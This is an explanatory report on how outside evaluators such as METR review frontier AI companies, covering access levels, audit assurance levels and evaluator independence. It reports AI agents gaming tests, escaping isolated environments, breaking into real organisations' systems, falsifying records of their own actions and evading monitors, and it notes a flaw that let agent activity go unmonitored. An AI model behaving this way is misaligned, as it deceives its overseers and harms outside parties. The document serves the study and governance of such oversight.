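METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, either by exploiting bugs in the tests or by using strategies that the tasks did not allow. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

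| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. In May, METR's own tests had helped support a conclusion that Anthropic's survey could not, but its June tests were inconclusive and it needed OpenAI's data to make up for them. Combining the evidence was sensible, though it left METR's judgement partly dependent on scores that OpenAI had supplied.

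METR also found the model's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, and the model had cheated in METR's own tests. Because this misbehaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had reported it, METR thought the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* raised a possible complication. Apollo Research had found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention being tested. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so.

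The incidents a company catches are also weak evidence of how many it misses. METR acknowledged that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. According to METR, outside testers who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 found weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring.

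In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of access. METR wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess whether the model was aligned.

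Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may be true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that METR had checked the threshold.

Six weeks later, METR published its much deeper assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the assessment took 11 weeks. METR's estimate of a rough doubling does not strictly contradict the system card, since METR was assessing a later date and was very uncertain about the exact figure. But the article reports that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased, so even a perfect test of Opus 5.5 could not have measured how much they helped Anthropic's researchers. METR needed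 internal data and interviews to estimate that.

### What outsiders had checked before the Hugging Face break-in

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders already had good reason to worry about AI agents inside companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 earlier incidents from METR's May study, the Frontier Risk Report. Agents had escaped from test environments, invented results and tried to hide what they had done. METR had also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and UK AISI had attacked the model's cyber safeguards. None of this work seems to have included an outside test of the environment that the agents later escaped from.

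The break-in began in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents managed to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, so a pre-release evaluation would not normally have covered it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for these tests, so UK AISI's earlier attacks on Sol's safeguards could not show whether the agents would stay contained. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but this was outside the scope of its investigation.

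METR's May study also covered an earlier period, February and March, so it could not have detected behavior that began in May. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another during training runs that month.

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 and cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments as a positive sign. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks OpenAI's commitments to its charitable mission, reports that the next day OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The group also quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its monitors of models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

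METR had mainly evaluated the model's capabilities, and OpenAI does not seem to have understood the significance of the agents' activity at the time, so the later break-in does not by itself show that the evaluation failed. But METR had treated the incidents that monitoring caught as evidence that monitoring worked, and it could not learn from those incidents where the monitors were switched off. A list of every internal use of the models, showing which ones OpenAI monitored, would have been a better way to find out.

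Red teaming could not have revealed who knew about the warning signs either. Not For Private Gain says the public does not know whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can halt releases, heard about the earlier escapes. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally requested the delay of a model. Minutes and incident records could show whether it had the chance to use its powers here.

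### What METR could establish afterwards

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

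The investigators mostly worked from records and interviews, much as document reviewers do. They could not query the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated it, but they found a good way to check whether the records were complete.

For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it said it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI then shared 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. The matches suggested that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A compliance reviewer could similarly take a random set of user complaints and check whether each appears in the company's incident log.

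In about 7% of the transcripts, the AI agents under investigation had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. This is unusual, since reviewers normally worry about a company's staff tidying up its records. METR found only small and obvious cases, but it could not rule out that an agent had successfully deleted evidence.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific case of Sol lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs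 were kept on a short leash*.

According to the same article, OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack. METR gives the formal scope as June 26 to July 13, but almost all of the transcripts it reviewed came from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI covered the full two months in a separate report, which METR did not check.

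METR established a great deal about what the agents did that week, but much less about how they came to behave that way or why OpenAI let the tests continue. Before the investigation, METR had called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, its investigators could not run the main model, and the investigation's scope excluded the causes in that model's training.

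### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the activity.

The instructions in these tests told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* attributes this to a miscommunication between Anthropic and Irregular, its evaluation partner. As at OpenAI, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

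Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR's outside investigation, before METR had published anything about the incidents. The set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its March review of the sabotage report on that model, METR (2026) had warned that Anthropic might be missing some misbehaviour. The incident was consistent with that warning, but METR was reviewing an argument about sabotage, not searching logs from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic did not know about the incident at the time, so it could not have disclosed it in answer to a direct question unless the question had prompted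 a new search.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed considerably between July and September. It first described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, it thought Claude had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. Anthropic also said it should not have relied only on Claude's writing to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

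The change came partly from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

An internal research model ended its attack after identifying its target as real, which made it seem more careful. But when Anthropic reran the incident from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. A reviewer who read only the original transcript could reasonably have concluded that the model would stop whenever it identified a real target.

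These experiments also have limits. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about applying these results to the real world because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

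Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, announced a planned independent review by METR. Anthropic later signed an eight-week agreement, which both sides can extend, giving METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. METR had published no findings from this investigation by November 5, so the detailed account of Claude's behaviour still came from Anthropic.

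Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Outside red teams had attacked the safeguards on Claude's products, and METR had reviewed written arguments about Claude's risks. As far as the published accounts show, neither check covered the connection between Irregular's test environment and the internet.

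Someone who read only the test instructions would have concluded that Claude was offline. Trying to open a public website from inside the test environment would have exposed the mistake almost immediately, but not the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that caused it. To learn that, an investigator would have had to read their correspondence or ask the people who set up the tests.

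## How much access reviewers get and what it lets them conclude

METR's investigators could not run the model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so they could not test how it would have behaved with different instructions or a different target. A more complete set of transcripts would not have helped with that.

### Eight kinds of access

Reviewers need several kinds of access, and plenty of one rarely makes up for the lack of another. The table pairs each kind with a claim a developer might make.

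| Access to | A claim that outsiders cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| The model, including versions without refusal training and copies saved during training | "Refusals are not hiding a dangerous ability" |
| Safeguards, as the company releases them | "The final filter blocks the attacks that beat the earlier one" |
| Logs | "Our models have not tried to evade oversight during internal use" |
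| Documents | "The board saw the red team's results before the release" |
| Staff | "Engineers follow the escalation procedure in practice" |
| Time | "Experts need weeks to break this safeguard" |
| Computing power | "We searched millions of transcripts and found no other incident" |
| Freedom to publish | "Outside reviewers found nothing worse than what the public has read" |

Reviewers benefit from access to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, because its behaviour can change as it trains. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite a training phase in which OpenAI's o3 went from mentioning evaluations 2% of the time to more than 20%. They also warn that a model may start to covertly pursue a goal of its own during training, known as scheming, and then learn to describe the scheming in innocent terms. A reviewer who tested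 only the released model would then see no trace of the scheming.

Reviewers need access to the final version of the safeguards. UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, so Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The outside testers who attacked that version did so in campaigns that OpenAI organised.

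Reviewers also need time and computing power, which are easy to overlook because they don't involve secrets. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, testers can refute the claim that a safeguard takes weeks to break, but they can't confirm it. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face attack cost about $400,000 in model usage for little more than a week of activity. If a nonprofit were given the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched for incidents, but no computing budget, it could examine only a sample.

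Freedom to publish makes no difference to what the reviewers themselves know, but it determines what anyone else can conclude from their work.

### Three levels of access for testing a model

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it. The paper separately considers evaluators' access to the model, the information they get about it and the time they have. It then proposes three levels of access and matches them to the three standards the code mentions.

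| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: testers also see some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in ability |
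| AL3 | White-box: testers see all the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Black-box access can still be much better than what an ordinary customer gets. A developer can let testers query a version of the model that never refuses, or switch off its filters, without showing them its internals. This is often enough to find out what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

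Grey-box access is useful for measuring rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the model's probabilities could calculate the chance of that answer by multiplying the probabilities of each word in it. But the calculation covers only one exact wording, and the model might express the same dangerous idea in thousands of ways.

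White-box testers can train the model briefly on examples of a task. If its score then rises sharply, the earlier low score probably reflected weak elicitation or a model that was holding back. Deeper access can also help the developer, since testers with more time and information can more easily notice when an alarming result came from a faulty test.

Describing access by a single level can mislead when reviewers get a lot of one kind of access and little of another. For its November study of research at Anthropic, METR had extensive internal information but did not run the unreleased models it was assessing, so its access doesn't fit any of the three levels. It is clearer to state each kind of access separately.

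### Four levels of assurance for a company

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. The levels indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Each level gives the auditor all the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, filters the auditor can switch off, some internal documents, and written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities, limited red teaming, and interviews about governance |
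| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to important systems, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, incident records, and staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red teaming, checking that the tested model is the released one, and comparing decisions with policy |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, relevant internal messages, and authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, reviewing major decisions as they happen, and looking for undisclosed training |
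| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering across the company's computers, and full access for several independently chosen teams | Testing hardware, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and attacks on the verification system itself |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and ways to protect companies' secrets. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

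Their cost estimates are very rough. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing, so money is probably not the main reason deeper audits are rare.

METR's ten-day evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was roughly at AAL-1. Its 11-week study of acceleration at Anthropic had some of the access that Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-2, but it covered one question and did not examine most of the company's safety practices. No published review seems to amount to an AAL-2 audit of a whole company.

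### Finding mistakes and ruling out deception

An auditor at AAL-1 mostly takes a company's statements at face value. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious conflicts between a policy and the paperwork. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch a company that was careless or reported only its most favourable results. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

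Suppose a developer says that it stopped training a model once outside testing began. An AAL-2 auditor could read the training records, interview the engineers and repeat the tests. Even if all the evidence supported the claim, the company could have trained another version and kept it out of the records. More interviews with people the company had chosen would not rule this out.

AAL-3 auditors would look for undisclosed training runs through compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work shown in its records. If the records explain 97% of the capacity, and the auditor knows about all the chips, any hidden training had to fit within the other 3%. That would rule out a secret training run that needed 20% of the capacity, but not a small amount of extra training to remove a model's refusals, which takes far less computing power than building the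 model did. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-3 audits to catch major undisclosed training runs, and only AAL-4 audits to catch relatively small ones.

Missing computing power would not prove that anyone had lied, because the company might simply keep poor records. That would also be worth knowing.

Even AAL-3 could fail if several people colluded or someone compromised the monitoring system. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes were extremely high. They designed AAL-4 for situations like a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to look for ways to cheat.

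METR's favourable reviews of Anthropic all fall well short of this. METR reported no sign that Anthropic had deceived it, but it was not equipped to rule out deception. Its reviews are therefore more useful to someone who worries about honest mistakes than to someone who distrusts the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do. This safeguard needs no new technology.

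### Right about a part, wrong about the company

Reviewers can also be misled when nobody has lied or made a mistake. Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", in which someone checks one part of a company properly but draws a wrong conclusion about the company from it.

*Portfolio blindness* means checking a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. A leading developer also has research models, previews for partners and versions built for particular customers. Even flawless outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might have revealed nothing about the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

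*Configuration drift* occurs when the system changes after the check, or when the system checked never quite matched the one users received. A company might relax a filter or give a model a new tool without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding automatically once those conditions change.

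Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests with Irregular, switching off the cyber filter was reasonable and an internet connection is ordinary, but together they were dangerous. Judging components separately can also overestimate risk, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk under strong controls.

The remaining error is to judge a company's security by its public product alone. A reviewer might find reliable logins and good monitoring for abuse, and conclude that the company is secure. But if the company stores its model weights carelessly, a thief could take them and run the model without any of those protections. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues, who suspect many other cases that the public doesn't know about.

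Deeper access to one system does little to prevent these errors. Reviewers also need to know which other systems exist, what computing hardware the company has, and who is responsible for what.

### What Anthropic has granted

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. One could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester working through an ordinary interface would probably have missed it. In its account, METR does not mention checking whether staff responded properly to the alerts the system did raise.

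Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September that the company would bring in embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did. CNBC (2026) reported that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

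METR's October terms, with near-employee access and no veto over its findings, are the clearest step towards keeping the pledge. Faculty's work and METR's differ enough that the label "embedded" is not very informative by itself.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues offer a useful test of employee-like access. An outside evaluator should be able to see what an employee doing a similar risk assessment, or a senior alignment researcher, would see. The company should also give evaluators anything else they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should explain that reason.

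### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman made a similar promise on September 12. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle would give the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table draws on the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on the reports by Mother Jones and ITPro.

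| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records | One training run |
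| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, the tests and their results, and safety-case documents | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which neither company has defined | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

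Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work in four areas, each of which corresponds to a claim for the team to assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A single attempt in the logs would refute the claim about internal use. But the Apollo team will see only certain models over certain periods, so finding no attempts wouldn't establish the claim for all of OpenAI's internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

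On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's limits on access might leave Apollo Research without a definite answer. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine and how this affected its conclusions. That right is valuable because readers learn much more from a statement like "we could not tell, because OpenAI did not show us these logs" than from silence.

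METR's agreement with OpenAI covers one training run, within which METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. It could find a serious failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, but it would not know whether other training runs had the same problem. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two organisations have agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

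Transluce's work is useful because a developer's alignment tests can miss a great deal. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the first assessment with another of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire's work looks closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which specialists help a company with its own assessment.

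Mowshowitz welcomed all four choices but pointed out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The agreements do allow considerably deeper review than testing a nearly finished model over a few days. But the access is not employee-like by Charnock, Williams and colleagues' definition, because an OpenAI employee studying the same questions could presumably look beyond one training run or ask a colleague for help without prior approval.

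### Who may talk to the assessors

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI chooses the list of employees whom the Apollo team may interview, though the team can suggest others. If somebody not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

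Suppose five of 200 employees know about a serious problem. If assessors interview ten people at random, the chance that they meet at least one of the five is about 23%. If the company chooses the ten, the chance could be zero, even if nobody intends to hide anything, because managers naturally suggest the people they consider most relevant. Letting staff approach the assessors privately would work much better than either, because only one of the five needs to come forward.

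The Apollo team also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But some facts exist only in people's memories. If OpenAI declines to confirm one of these, Apollo Research is free to report that it declined, and the public might learn nothing more.

Staff also need to feel safe talking to outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues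 were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors, was finalising their contracts, and considered working with independent safety organisations a core part of its work.

The public can't tell which account is right, and both may be, since someone can break a real confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. The effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who is right. If they can't tell what they may share, their safest choice is to say very little, and an assessor will struggle to distinguish a cautious employee from one with nothing to report. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing the rules for talking to assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

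After the November announcement, all three former employees said OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to when Altman had already publicly committed to it. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

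### Leaks and stolen keys

Companies have good reasons to be careful about access. A reviewer who studies a filter learns where it is weak, and an attacker could use that knowledge. Even the word probabilities that grey-box testers see can help someone work out a model's size and design. Evaluators who work with several developers could also accidentally pass useful knowledge from one to another.

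When reviewers work on site, some of what they learn is harder to control, because they overhear conversations and notice things outside their assignment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge this risk but add that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor could be less of a threat to trade secrets than an employee who can join one immediately.

A stolen password or key could be more dangerous than an indiscreet reviewer, because a thief with deep access might be able to copy a model's weights, remove its safety controls or plant a hidden flaw. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The theft would have been far more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model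 without safeguards.

Companies also face legal risk, because a court may order an outside reviewer to hand over its findings. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court made the bank hand over its security consultant's report. A developer may hesitate to let anyone write down a problem that could later support a lawsuit. That hesitation is understandable, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept less scrutiny.

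### Outside tests that went out of bounds

OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that models had gone beyond the intended limits of two outside cybersecurity evaluations. Both sets of testers were working with reduced safeguards so that they could measure what the models could do.

UK AISI built simulated networks for models to attack and connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. In one of the Sol events, the model used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view and opened accounts with real internet services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the attempt failed and there is no evidence that the server affected anyone.

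The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack, but had not explicitly told them what they could do on the open internet. It thinks this omission may have contributed to the incident. The evaluation began on July 25, and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. Staff contained the activity within about an hour, but did not notify OpenAI until August 3.

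Irregular had intended its test to be offline and had told the models so, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, paused the evaluations and notified those affected.

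These incidents are a strong argument for better test environments but a weak one for restricting reviewers in general, since reading board minutes or interviewing engineers poses no comparable danger. Testers who want to measure the most a model can do in a cyberattack have to remove its safeguards, which leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, how testers isolate and monitor the models, when they must stop, and how quickly they must report an incident.

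### What protection costs the reviewer

Many of the protections companies use come from banking, nuclear inspections and corporate mergers. They make deeper access possible, but most also make the reviewer's work harder.

Reading on site is probably the most familiar form of access. Reviewers work in a secured room on the company's devices, and someone may screen their notes before the notes leave the building. Charnock, Williams and colleagues favour this because the company does not have to send sensitive material or login details over the internet. But reviewers may be unable to use their own tools, show a puzzling result to a specialist elsewhere, or return to a document while writing the report.

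If the company logs what reviewers open, it can deter misuse and trace a leak. It can also see which leads they are following and perhaps identify an employee who pointed them to a file. At a company where staff already fear contact with outsiders, that could discourage the conversations reviewers need. One solution is to give the logs to a security team that may examine them only when it suspects a breach.

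Many companies also limit each person to the information needed for their task. This is sensible security, but reviewers can't request a record if they don't know it exists. An index of the records, even without their contents, would let reviewers ask better questions.

With split teams, only a few reviewers see the most sensitive material, often under a stricter confidentiality agreement. Their colleagues then have to trust a judgement they can't check. If separate teams examine the model, the test environment and the security controls, each might find its own part satisfactory and miss a danger that arises from the combination. A lead reviewer who sees everything could prevent this, but the theft of that reviewer's laptop would do the most damage.

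Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. The company would reveal less, but reviewers would have to trust the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries were unreliable during METR's investigation at OpenAI, which is a reason for caution.

Technical methods may eventually reduce the conflict between security and access. An interface can let evaluators measure a model's internals without giving them its weights, but only in the ways the interface supports. Anthropic and UK AISI have also tested secure enclaves, protected computing environments that keep each side's material hidden from the other, though so far only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

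Reviewers also sometimes need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that learns them could train its next model to pass, making the test useless. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI and Google DeepMind in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. However, this means Google's engineers can't easily point out a faulty question, so evaluators who keep their prompts secret need someone else to check the prompts.

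## Who is independent, competent and secure enough to be let in

In October 2026, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic expects such evaluators to have deep expertise, including an understanding of how an evaluation can go wrong when a model only pretends to be aligned. They must own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. Anthropic also lists access and freedom to publish, but evaluators depend on Anthropic for both. A candidate also needs experience assessing organisations, enough security to protect the company's secrets, and a willingness to publish unfavourable findings even if the company might not invite them back.

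### What a candidate needs

A reviewer is financially independent if an unfavourable report would cost them little. Payment should never depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues think this rule is not enough, because a reviewer may still expect future work or continued access to depend on pleasing the company. They also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often cap each client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet in an industry with so few customers. A firm that earned all its income in equal fees from AI developers would get 20% from each if it had five clients, and would need seven to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that the cap for AI may have to be higher, unless the firm also earns money from other work.

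Reviewers' careers can also tie them to developers. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding the organisation, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Such experience helps reviewers know where to look for problems. But former employees may still own shares, which are hard to sell quickly if the company is private. A reviewer who hopes to work at the company one day also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

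Reviewers should also choose their own methods and decide for themselves what counts as a failure. This can be difficult even for reviewers that take no fees. When METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were inconclusive, for example, it had to rely partly on scores that OpenAI supplied.

Technical skill is scarce, and using it can be expensive. One evaluator said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that to run a responsible test involving serious, unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about them. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which seems like poor advice given what happened when models in other cyber tests got online. Barnes says METR has struggled to hire enough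 researchers despite the funds it has raised, so more money would not solve every problem.

Testing a model also takes different skills from checking an organisation. Someone who can quickly bypass a model's safety filter may never have sampled a company's records or interviewed a nervous employee.

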